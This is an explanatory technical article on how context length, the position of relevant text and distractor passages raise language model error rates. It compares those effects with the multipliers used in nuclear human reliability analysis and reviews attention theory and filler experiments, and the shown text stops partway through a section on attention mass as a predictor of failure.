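# How context length and the position of information affect language model reliability

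## Context windows, error rates and the multiplier used in human reliability analysis

People use large language models to answer questions about contracts, repair software and grade the work of other models. The input is often long, such as several hundred pages or the record of a day's work. Models tend to make more mistakes as the input grows. They also tend to make more mistakes when the relevant passage is in an unfavourable position or is surrounded by similar or contradictory passages. Engineers call the loss of accuracy with longer inputs "context rot", whatever its cause.

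Estimating how often a model will fail requires knowing whether these losses follow a rule. Safety analysts at nuclear plants face a comparable problem with human operators, and for decades they have multiplied a base error rate by numbers that represent bad working conditions. A long or cluttered input might multiply a model's error rate in a similarly regular way, as a heavy workload is assumed to do for a person, or its effect might vary so much with the model, version and task that no single number describes it.

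### Tokens and the context window

Models process text in units called tokens. According to Google's documentation, as reported by the website AI Toolbox, tokens include words, parts of words, punctuation and whitespace, so a text has more tokens than words. A common rule of thumb, repeated in Neurogenomics' *Managing Context*, is that a token is about three quarters of a word, but this is no longer reliable for every model. According to *Claude Context Window*, a vendor's guide from 2026, Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward break the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than their predecessors did. A million tokens then hold about 555,000 words, rather than the 750,000 given by the rule of thumb. A comparison of two models "at 100,000 tokens" may therefore involve different amounts of text.

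Context length is the number of tokens that a user or a program gives the model to read for one answer. The context window is the largest context length the model accepts. Developers usually quote a slightly larger figure because they also count the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, for example, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The difference can be considerable, as in OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, leaving 128,000 for the output.

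Leading models in late 2026 usually have context windows of about one million tokens. These include GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,048,576 tokens in AI Toolbox's comparison), and the three larger models in the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts 200,000. Windows grew to this size quickly. The team behind Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, recalls in Google's *What is a long context window?* that it went from 128,000 tokens to 512,000, then to a million, and to ten million in internal research.

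These figures describe how much text a model can take in, which is a poor guide to how well it uses that text. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's million-token window, while Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Both claims can be true, because finding a plainly stated fact is among the easier tasks for a model with a long input, and a retrieval rate of 99% still means one failure in a hundred.

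### What fills the window

The context window holds the conversation itself as well as any documents the user pastes in. A chat program normally resends the whole exchange to the model with every new message, so the input grows with each turn even when each message is short. Neurogenomics puts the growth at around 1,000 tokens per turn.

Tool output usually takes up more space than both when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by running searches, opening files or executing code. Each result goes into the context. Neurogenomics estimates about 3,000 tokens for a 500-line file, 5,000 to 10,000 for a web search, and 5,000 to 20,000 for a stack trace, the listing a program prints when it crashes. At those rates, fifty web searches would fill a quarter to a half of a million-token window.

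Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a small coding job in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, with an illustrative token count for every step. Instructions, saved notes and project rules take up 7,850 tokens before the user types anything. The user then asks the agent to fix a login bug, in a 45-token request. The agent reads four files (6,900 tokens), searches the code, edits two files and runs the tests, whose output adds 1,200 tokens. By the time it reports the fix, the context holds about 19,700 tokens, and the user's request makes up about 0.23% of them.

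Context length can fall as well as rise during a run. Claude Code can replace a conversation with a summary, a step Anthropic calls compaction, which removes the full tool outputs. The agent can also delegate research to a second agent with a separate context. In the simulation, the second agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. Both methods keep the input short but lose detail, which makes it harder to estimate an agent's error rate from the length of its run.

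### The needle test

The needle test is the simplest experiment that offers more control than a coding session. The experimenter takes a long text, such as a collection of essays, and inserts one unrelated sentence, such as "The spare key to the gallery is in the blue teapot." The model receives the entire text and a question about where the spare key is, and an answer that names the teapot counts as correct. The experimenter repeats the trial, varying the text's length and the sentence's depth, and records the share of correct answers for each combination. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers, credits such tests with uncovering context rot.

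Nearly all experiments on the subject vary one or more of the input's length, the position of the relevant material, and the content around it. To change the length, experimenters add filler, which is text the task doesn't need, and leave the question and the planted sentence unchanged. To change the position, they move the planted sentence, for example from the opening to the middle, without rewording it. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models made weak use of material in the middle. To change the surrounding content, experimenters add distractors, which are passages a model could mistake for the right one. If the planted sentence says where a spare key is kept, a distractor might mention the key to the gallery's front door or say that the spare key is under the doormat.

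The effects of length and position are hard to separate. Suppose an experimenter plants a sentence halfway through a text of 10,000 tokens, then lengthens the text to a million tokens while keeping the sentence halfway. The sentence is now 500,000 tokens from the end instead of 5,000. Keeping it 5,000 tokens from the end would move it to within the last half a percent of the text. No design can lengthen a text and hold both relative position and distance from the end fixed, so every measurement of the effect of length depends on a choice about position. Filler can also distort the results, since a long stretch of ordinary prose may well contain something that resembles the answer by accident.

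The basic test is also easy because the question shares its key words with the planted sentence. A model can succeed by matching words, without combining facts or drawing an inference, so it can score high on this test and much lower on harder tasks over the same text.

### Points of accuracy and ratios of error

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, but a risk estimate needs the error probability, which is one minus the accuracy. A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. If accuracy falls from 98% to 96% as the input grows, the error probability doubles from 2% to 4%.

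The number to compare with a workload factor is the error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy with the long input) ÷ (1 − accuracy with the short input)

Some invented cases show how far it can depart from the loss in points.

| Accuracy, short input | Accuracy, long input | Points lost | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 2 | 21 |
| 98% | 96% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| 60% | 58% | 2 | 1.05 |

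A two-point loss in accuracy multiplies the error rate by 21 if accuracy starts at 99.9%, but barely changes it if accuracy starts low. Two models that lose the same number of points on a chart can therefore have very different error multipliers. Some publications divide long-input accuracy by short-input accuracy. For a fall from 98% to 96%, that ratio is about 98%, even though the error rate has doubled from 2% to 4%.

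Error ratios are hard to measure well when errors are rare. With 100 questions per condition, the doubling from 2% to 4% is a difference between two wrong answers and four, which chance often produces. An 80% chance of detecting such a doubling at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 1,100 separate questions in each condition. If the model makes no errors on the short input, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Even 200 correct answers out of 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%.

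### Human reliability analysis and SPAR-H

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that people will fail at specified tasks, so that a risk assessment of a plant can include human failures alongside those of pumps and valves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which the Idaho National Laboratory developed. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) describes it as a cognitively based technique. The NRC has since published a more general methodology, *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021), but SPAR-H is the better comparison here because its arithmetic is simple.

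The analyst first decides whether the task is mainly diagnosis, working out what is going on, or action, carrying out a step. Each has a nominal error probability, the probability assumed before the conditions of the task come in. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, the manual of August 2005, sets it at 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors, conditions that raise or lower the probability of error: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating carries a multiplier. A multiplier of 1 leaves the probability as it was, a larger one raises it, and a few ratings for especially good conditions lower it. The result is a product:

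error probability = nominal error probability × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

For an operator diagnosing a fault under high stress in a moderately complex situation, with everything else normal, the manual multiplies the base error probability of 0.01 by 2 for stress and by 2 for complexity. The result is 0.04, or one error in 25 attempts. Multiplying by several large numbers could give an impossible probability above 1, so when three or more factors are adverse, the manual multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability.

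None of the eight factors is called workload. Stress is the closest by definition, since the manual lists excessive workload as a source of stress. A long input is more like complexity, which covers how much a person has to keep in mind and sort through. Available time also overlaps with workload in people, who feel overloaded when they have too little time for the work. For diagnosis, the manual's multipliers go up to 5 for stress and for complexity, and up to 10 when time is barely adequate. When time is plainly inadequate, the manual treats failure as certain. For scale, a multiplier of 5 would lower a model's accuracy from 98% on short inputs to 90%.

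These multipliers are not precise measurements. In 2007, Boring and Blackman traced most of them to an older method called THERP, whose tables combine data with expert judgement. They also note that industry and regulators use SPAR-H widely. Multipliers can evidently be useful to practitioners even if not every value comes from an experiment, provided the conditions they represent behave in a roughly regular way.

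### Four properties of a workload-like factor

Context length, or any other feature of the input, can serve as an error multiplier for language models only if error rises steadily with it, by an amount that can be measured and that carries over to other models and tasks. Its effect must also be separable from the effects of other factors.

A steady rise need not be linear; SPAR-H's own multipliers for complexity rise unevenly, from 1 to 2 to 5. But a longer input should not produce fewer errors than a shorter one, beyond what chance explains, and the rise should be gradual enough to allow reasonable estimates of the error rate between two tested lengths. If a model held its accuracy up to 300,000 tokens and collapsed at 350,000, its error rate would never fall as inputs grew, but tests at only 200,000 and 400,000 tokens would give misleading estimates for the lengths between them.

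To measure an effect, an analyst needs an error ratio with a usefully narrow range of uncertainty. If the data are as consistent with a doubling of errors as with a tenfold increase, the analyst knows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

A multiplier is worth putting in a table because it can be used beyond the setting where it was measured. SPAR-H applies the same factor of 2 for high stress to different operators in different control rooms. The equivalent for language models would be a ratio that one team measures on one model and task and another team can apply, at least roughly, to a different model or the next version of the same one. A ratio that holds only for the model and task it was measured on can still inform estimates there, but every new model needs its own experiment.

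The factors need to be separable because the formula multiplies them together, so an effect included in two factors is counted twice. Longer inputs usually contain more distractors and push the relevant passage further from the end, and in agent runs they tend to go with harder tasks. In SPAR-H, a misleading instrument display raises the ergonomics multiplier, up to 50, regardless of the operator's stress. A misleading document in a model's input would likewise need its own factor. An experiment that adds 100,000 tokens of closely related documents cannot show how much of the damage comes from the length and how much from the resemblance.

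## What the theory of attention predicts

Explanations of context rot usually start from attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Attention divides a fixed total among all the text in the input, so adding text can reduce the share that goes to the relevant passage, and a distractor can reduce it far more than filler does. A separate theory explains why text in the middle of an input might have less influence than text at either end. Both theories describe the inside of a model, and deriving an error probability from them requires further assumptions.

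### How softmax divides attention

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work the same way but have different learned settings. When the model is about to answer, each head computes a "query" from the last token. The query is a list of numbers that represents the kind of information to look for. The head also computes a similar list, called a "key", for every token in the input. To score a token, the head multiplies each number in the query by the matching number in the token's key, adds up the products, and scales the sum. A higher score means a closer match.

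The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head mixes the contents of the tokens in these proportions and passes the mixture on. Softmax never gives a token a share of exactly zero, so every token added to the input reduces the others' shares.

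Suppose that the relevant text has the score z, and that D competing pieces of text of the same size each have the lower score z − m. The number m is the margin. The attention mass on the relevant text is then:

attention mass = e^z ÷ (e^z + D e^(z − m)) = 1 ÷ (1 + D e^(−m))

When the relevant text outscores each competitor by 12, it receives about 0.99 of the attention with 1,000 competitors, about 0.84 with 32,000, and about 0.14 with a million. With just three competitors that match its score, it receives only 0.25. In this formula, competitors' scores therefore matter much more than their number, since one competitor with an equal score takes as much attention as about 163,000 that trail by 12.

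Rearranging the formula gives the margin that keeps the attention mass at a chosen level s:

m = ln D + ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

Each tenfold increase in the number of competitors requires a margin about 2.3 higher. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same result for competitors with random scores. If the average gap stays fixed while the input grows, the attention mass on the relevant token falls towards zero. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) derives the logarithmic requirement for the worst case and applies it to thinking mode, where a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. According to its proof, attending to this reasoning cannot help much unless some step of it has already given the planted statement a noticeable share of attention.

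### Margins in real models

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured margins in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using only its retrieval heads, the 1–2% of heads that fetch relevant information from the input. The relevant passage's margin was about 7 to 10 over passages of repeated filler ("The grass is green"), but only 2 to 3 over "hard" passages, which were Wikipedia texts on the same topic that lacked the answer.

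At the midpoints of these ranges, 8.5 and 2.5, the formula can be applied to an input of 128,000 tokens, which holds roughly 1,000 passages of the length used in the study. If all of them are filler, the relevant passage receives about 0.83 of the attention. Replacing 100 of them with hard passages cuts this to about 0.11, and replacing the other 900 as well cuts it to about 0.01. The first 100 replacements cause most of the predicted loss, and Gao and colleagues prove that earlier replacements always cause larger losses when hard passages replace weaker ones.

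The same study also gives a reason not to equate attention mass with accuracy. Dividing all scores by a number below 1 before the softmax step widens the gaps between them, which should favour the relevant passage. But when the researchers divided by 0.9, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard passages. Their explanation is that the model was trained with the ordinary setting, so the change disrupted the rest of its processing.

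Attention in large models may also spread more slowly than the formula suggests. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, the smallest number of positions that together hold 95% of the attention rose from about 32 at 2,000 tokens to about 140 at 32,000. A sixteenfold increase in length therefore spread the attention over only four to five times as many positions.

Dilution is a property of softmax, which developers can adjust or replace. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that softmax shares must spread out as inputs grow if the scores stay within fixed bounds. An alternative function called entmax can give low-scoring tokens a share of exactly zero, and so keep the same pattern at any length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes retrieval failures in very large inputs to softmax and examines a remedy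 that multiplies every score by k ln N, where N is the number of competitors and k is a constant. If the relevant text's original score exceeds the competitors' scores by m, their combined weight relative to it becomes N^(1 − km), which shrinks as the input grows if km is greater than 1. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also finds that attention must sharpen at the right rate as inputs lengthen, or a head can no longer tell relevant tokens from the rest. Two models with the same context window could therefore respond quite differently to the same filler.

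### A decay law in a small trained model

The basic formula takes the margin as given and constant. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) studied a model small enough to analyse completely, with one layer and one head. Its task is to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last. They trained it on random sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. Their main version uses rotary position encoding, a common method that makes scores depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions.

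For a sequence of L tokens, their decay law is:

attention mass on the target = 1 ÷ (1 + (L − 1) r)

Here r is the average weight of the other tokens relative to the target's. If every other token scores at least μ below the target, then r is at most e^(−μ), which sets a lower bound on the target's share. The equation is true by arithmetic for any set of scores, but it is useful as a law because the measured r hardly changed with length. When Singh and colleagues plotted the inverse of the attention mass against length, a straight line accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation.

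The derivation assumes that all keys share a common component and that the query contains the same component, rotated to match the target's distance. It also assumes that differences in content average out, that the target outscores every other position, and that the scores of distant tokens level off. These assumptions suit a task that depends on position alone, but not a search for one clause in a long contract where dozens of others resemble it.

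Accuracy followed the dilution only loosely. When the target was the token just before the last, accuracy fell from 100% at 12 tokens to 83% at 48, where the fitted line puts the attention mass at about 0.54. A two-layer version that copied from three places back still scored 100% at 48 tokens. Models with learned absolute positions, which learn a separate code for each position, dropped abruptly from 100% at up to 16 tokens to about 7% on longer sequences. That is close to the 5% expected from guessing, because training had never updated the codes for later positions.

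### The strongest of many distractors

Competing passages in a real document don't all have the same score, and one with a very high score can draw as much attention away from the relevant passage as thousands with low scores. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) treat the scores of N competing passages, or distractors, as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The largest score grows roughly as σ√(2 ln N), which is about 3.7σ for 1,000 distractors and 5.3σ for a million. If the relevant passage's score is fixed, some distractor will eventually outscore it as N grows, so its lead over the average distractor must grow at least this fast.

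To turn this into a statement about accuracy, the proof assumes that the model does no better than some baseline accuracy, a, whenever the attention mass on the relevant text falls below a threshold. One distractor with a high enough score can push it below. For a threshold of one half, "high enough" means matching the relevant text's own score. If each distractor has the probability q of staying under that level, all N do so with probability q^N, and therefore:

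accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) q^N

Suppose one distractor in 10,000 scores high enough and the baseline is zero. Accuracy can then be at most 99% with 100 distractors, 90% with 1,000, 37% with 10,000 and practically zero with 100,000.

A margin that grows as √(2 ln N) is necessary but not sufficient. It accounts only for the strongest distractor, while the combined weight of the others keeps growing and eventually requires a margin of the order of ln N. For a million distractors and σ = 1, the first requirement is about 5.3 and the second is at least 13.8. Ghaffari and colleagues define N as the number of "effective" distractors, those with a realistic chance of scoring near the relevant text, rather than all the tokens in the input. A million tokens of plain filler may contain very few.

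The researchers' own checks on two small open models, with 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences, support the rough scale of the prediction but not its assumptions. In Llama-3-8B, the average highest score was 93% to 97% of the predicted value. In Gemma-3-4B, it was close to the prediction with 20 and 100 sentences but about 50% higher than predicted with 50. Gemma's scores were not normally distributed with any number of distractors, and with 100 they were not independent either. Gemma still answered all 30 questions correctly. The researchers therefore treat the theorem as a diagnostic, not as a calibrated forecast for any model.

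### Why the start and the end have an advantage

Position matters partly because of the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Every token can therefore draw on the first one. From the second layer onwards, information from the first token reaches the last token both directly and through all the tokens in between, which picked up some of it in earlier layers.

An untrained network is the simplest case. Its attention scores are random, so on average each token divides its attention equally among itself and all the tokens before it. The table shows how much each of four tokens contributes to the last token's final state. The right-hand column includes residual connections, which add a token's state before a layer to that layer's output. In this example, the earlier state makes up half of the result.

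| Position | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 (end) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Attention alone increasingly favours tokens at the start of the context as layers are added. Residual connections also carry the last token's information directly to the output, but tokens in the middle have neither advantage.

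Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network with a causal mask and no residual connections, all influence converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. Real models, which have residual connections, do not behave like this. Two papers from early 2026 add these connections to the analysis but reach different conclusions about how much of the position bias comes from training.

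*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the U-shape for networks with random weights. To check the derivation, the paper measures how strongly a small change at each position alters the final state of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, over 2,048 tokens. In the untrained model, the ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted ranking, with or without rotary encoding. The strongest positions had about 100 times the effect of the weakest before training, and about 1,000 times after.

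*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) predicts the influence of each position from how strongly each layer's attention changes the state it receives, as measured in trained models. In this account, the causal mask pulls influence towards the start, while residual connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens pull it towards the end. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. It was 0.62 without residual connections and 0.60 with a fixed weight of one half in every layer.

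Chowdhury fairly objects that weights taken from trained models cannot separate the causal effects of architecture from those of training. But the poor fit of the fixed weights suggests that a finished model's profile depends heavily on values it acquires in training, so the architecture alone would not be enough to predict it.

### Training on different retrieval demands

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) produced the U-shape by choosing what models had to learn. They trained GPT-2 models and a one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model from scratch on lists of 64 items. One task was to recall the whole list, which makes every position equally useful, and another was to recall only the last one to seven items. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those trained to recall the last few items did better near the end. GPT-2 models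 trained on both tasks together developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The researchers regard the curve as an adaptation to mixed demands, since ordinary text also often requires recent information and sometimes distant information.

Architecture still plays a part in this account. T5, a model whose encoder reads the list in both directions, had a flat curve when trained on whole lists. When the researchers disabled layers with strong attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content, the advantage for early items disappeared, while recall of the last few items barely changed. Wu and colleagues had found a similar interaction between architecture and training data in small networks. Deeper networks favoured early positions even when the training data did not, but a U-shape appeared only when the data favoured both the first and the last position.

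### Whether the weak middle is inevitable

Chowdhury concludes that the weak middle is a "structural inevitability" of deep models of this type, but writes in the paper's statement of scope that the bias may be surmountable and that the influence measure does not directly measure retrieval accuracy. The available evidence supports only the second, more modest position.

The best evidence for the stronger claim is that training deepened the trough in Qwen2-0.5B, but the trough is an average over ordinary documents, in which no question singles out a passage in the middle. A model that uses the middle only when a question requires it would also show little average influence there. The trained model had also learned sharp local peaks at the boundaries between documents, including some well inside the input, so attention can evidently reach the middle.

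Some trained models show little or no weakness in their answers when the relevant information is in the middle of the input. The Llama model in Salvatore and colleagues' experiment recalled lists almost perfectly from every position after learning both tasks, although it tended to start at either end. It showed a slight U-shape on a related sequence-completion task. In Ghaffari and colleagues' test, Gemma's attention was U-shaped with 20 and 50 distractor sentences, but the model made no errors. Further training can also reduce the weakness. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B, a Chinese open model, through extra training on long texts. At first, the model assigned especially low probabilities to correct answers when the planted text was 30% to 80% of the way through the input. The difference shrank considerably as training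 went on.

The architecture seems to give information in some positions more influence than in others, and training can strengthen, offset or hide this tendency. Position can therefore affect one version of a model and not the next, even if both have the same architecture. If a question is easy, even a large difference in influence may not change the answer.

### Gradual decline or sudden failure

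If accuracy simply followed attention mass, errors would rise smoothly with the number of competitors, D. As long as D e^(−m) is small, the lost attention is nearly proportional to D, so doubling D would roughly double the error probability.

The curve is very different if the model answers correctly whenever the relevant text holds at least half of the attention, and fails otherwise. Added filler then does no harm until the number of competitors reaches e^m, where m is the margin. This limit is about 22,000 competitors for a margin of 10, 163,000 for a margin of 12, and 1.2 million for a margin of 14. Raising the margin by 2 multiplies the limit by more than seven, which is roughly the ratio of a full million-token window to a long report.

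A benchmark score can decline smoothly with context length even if individual questions have such thresholds. The score averages over many questions, and if their margins differ, the model can fail suddenly on each one at a different length. The slope would then depend on the choice of questions as well as the model.

The theory alone can't determine which of these cases applies. Margins depend on the model's training and on the wording of the question and the text, and only experiments can show how many passages in a given document draw substantial attention away from the right one. A model also combines many heads over many layers, so one head's failure may not matter if another attends to the right passage. Experiments are therefore also needed to test whether low attention mass on a passage predicts a wrong answer.

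## Experiments that add text while the task stays the same

Experiments that add filler to a prompt test whether length alone raises error. Early experiments found large drops in accuracy within a few thousand tokens. Later ones found that neutral text caused almost no drop on some tasks and models, and substantial drops on others. Part of the disagreement is about which kinds of filler add only length.

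### Padding a two-fact problem

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each require two facts. One paragraph might state that Julie is younger than Julian and another that Samantha is younger than Julie, and the model must say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They padded 300 such questions from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000. The padding consisted of passages from books, paragraphs from other questions, or copies of the two relevant paragraphs.

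Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell from 92% to 68%, so the error rate quadrupled at a length that now seems very short. Accuracy fell even when the padding was copies of the relevant paragraphs, so that the models didn't have to search for them or ignore other text, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less in this version. Padding with book passages usually lowered accuracy more than padding with paragraphs from similar problems. The researchers had expected the reverse, as the attention-share formula would also predict, because similar paragraphs should compete more strongly for attention.

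Some of the added errors were failures to follow instructions. As inputs grew, models more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong, and some became more likely to answer "false". Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in most models, but by about the same amount at every length. Only GPT-4 benefited more on longer inputs.

### Correct recitation, wrong answers

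A model may fail on a long input because it can't find the relevant text, or because it finds the text but uses it badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these failures in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between them.

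They used four tasks. In the simplest, the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. The others came from the standard tests GSM8K (school mathematics, with worked steps included in the evidence), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The main models were Llama-3.1-8B, which has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and Mistral-7B, which has a window of 32,000.

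In separate runs, the researchers asked each model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and they gave a score of zero for any deviation. The table compares these recitation scores with accuracy on the problems. The error ratios are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model and task | Exact recitation, no filler | Exact recitation, 30,000 tokens | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens | Error ratio |
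|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 100% | 83% | 96% | 11% | 22 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 99.1% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 75.5% | 2.0 |
| Llama, MMLU | 97.0% | 97.0% | 63.2% | 39.0% | 1.7 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 100% | 89.2% | 57.3% | 9.7% | 2.1 |
| Mistral, sums | 100% | 99% | 68% | 2% | 3.1 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 95.3% | 84.6% | 70.6% | 36.4% | 2.2 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 97.4% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 33.8% | 1.4 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 81.5% | 91.0% | 34.8% | 0% | 1.5 |

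The clearest cases are Llama on MMLU and Mistral on sums, where accuracy fell sharply but recitation hardly changed. In several other rows recitation also got worse, so "perfect retrieval" in the paper's title is too strong for the longest inputs. For Llama on sums, the contrast is clearer at 7,500 tokens, where accuracy fell by 59 points and recitation by 8.

Reciting text on request is also a different task from answering a question. A model that can copy a passage when told to may still fail to use it when it has to answer immediately, and in the MMLU runs models had to reply with only an option number. The experiment therefore shows that models can lose accuracy on text they can reproduce, but not that they retrieved the text while answering.

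### Blank space and masked text

Essays can distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with spaces instead. In one version, the spaces stood between the evidence and the question. In another, they came before both, which kept the evidence next to the question at every length. Finally, the researchers masked the filler, blocking all attention to it without changing the distance between the evidence and the question. The table gives the points of accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens.

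| Model and task | Essays between | Spaces between | Spaces before both | Masked filler between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
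| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Performance fell in every condition. It fell less with spaces than with essays in every row, and usually less still when the evidence stayed next to the question, so content and distance both seem to matter. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to length alone. But Llama's performance fell more with masked filler than with visible spaces on all four tasks, and more than with the essays on two of them, even though masking removes a distraction and so should not make a model worse.

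The numbers are also noisy, because the researchers ran each experiment once. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K without filler ranges from 64.2% to 70.6% across their result tables. With masked filler, Llama's accuracy on sums fell by 70 points at 26,250 tokens but by 50 at 30,000.

Three commercial models of the time were less affected by spaces inserted between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added up the variables perfectly at every length. On the other tasks, their scores at 30,000 tokens changed by between -7 and +6.2 points, with both extremes on GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude was probably failing to answer in the required form. Its published results for sums and HumanEval match each other at every length, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

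### Reciting the evidence first

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose shortening the input before the model solves the problem. The model first copies out the relevant evidence, then receives a new prompt containing only this copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original input, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The copy evidently contained enough information to solve many problems that Mistral had got wrong with the full input. This result is better evidence for the paper's thesis than the recitation scores are.

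The method raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% even without filler, so not all of the gain comes from the shorter input. GPT-4o gained less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. Its largest improvement was from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens, and it did not improve on the easier task at 128,000 tokens. The method also depends on the model copying the right passages, because the model can't recover an omitted passage from the second prompt.

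### Neutral text against competing text

Yinuo Liu (2026) replied to this work in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, which tests five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a needle test. Each input contains a planted statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to give the river's code. Within each trial, the planted statement and question stay the same, and all padded inputs have the same length. The filler is neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), competing (other statements about secret codes), or masked.

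Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models were similarly stable up to 4,000 tokens, while OLMo-2-1B fell to 0.91 at 2,048. When competing statements took the place of the filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was between 0.11 and 0.21 from 8,000 tokens upwards.

Most of that drop in accuracy came from direct contradictions. Liu drew the subjects of the competing statements at random from 51 nouns, so some statements gave a different code for the river. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Statements about the codes of other things made very little difference, but Liu could test them separately from contradictions only on short inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more with competing statements contained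 at least one contradiction.

Liu measures the damage more finely as a loss, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the right code's probability in the short input and its probability in the long one. A loss of 1, called one nat, means the probability fell by a factor of about 2.7. Inputs with at least one rival had 9 to 110 times the average loss of inputs with none, depending on the model. These are ratios of logarithms, so they are not SPAR-H error multipliers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, a single rival raised the average loss from 0.03 to 1.37 nats, and six or more raised it to 3.45.

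Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nothing in the input marks one code as true and the other as false. A model that divided its probability equally between two codes would lose 0.69 nats, about half of the loss measured with one rival. With six rivals, an equal division would produce a loss of 1.95 nats. The very low accuracy at 32,000 tokens, where an input contained about 50 rivals on average, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could handle competing material that a careful reader could sort out.

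### Attention mass as a predictor

Liu also tested whether the attention mass on the planted statement predicts failure. For each model, Liu chose the eight attention heads that attended most to the statement in the short input and recorded their average attention mass on the statement in every trial. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this mass explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

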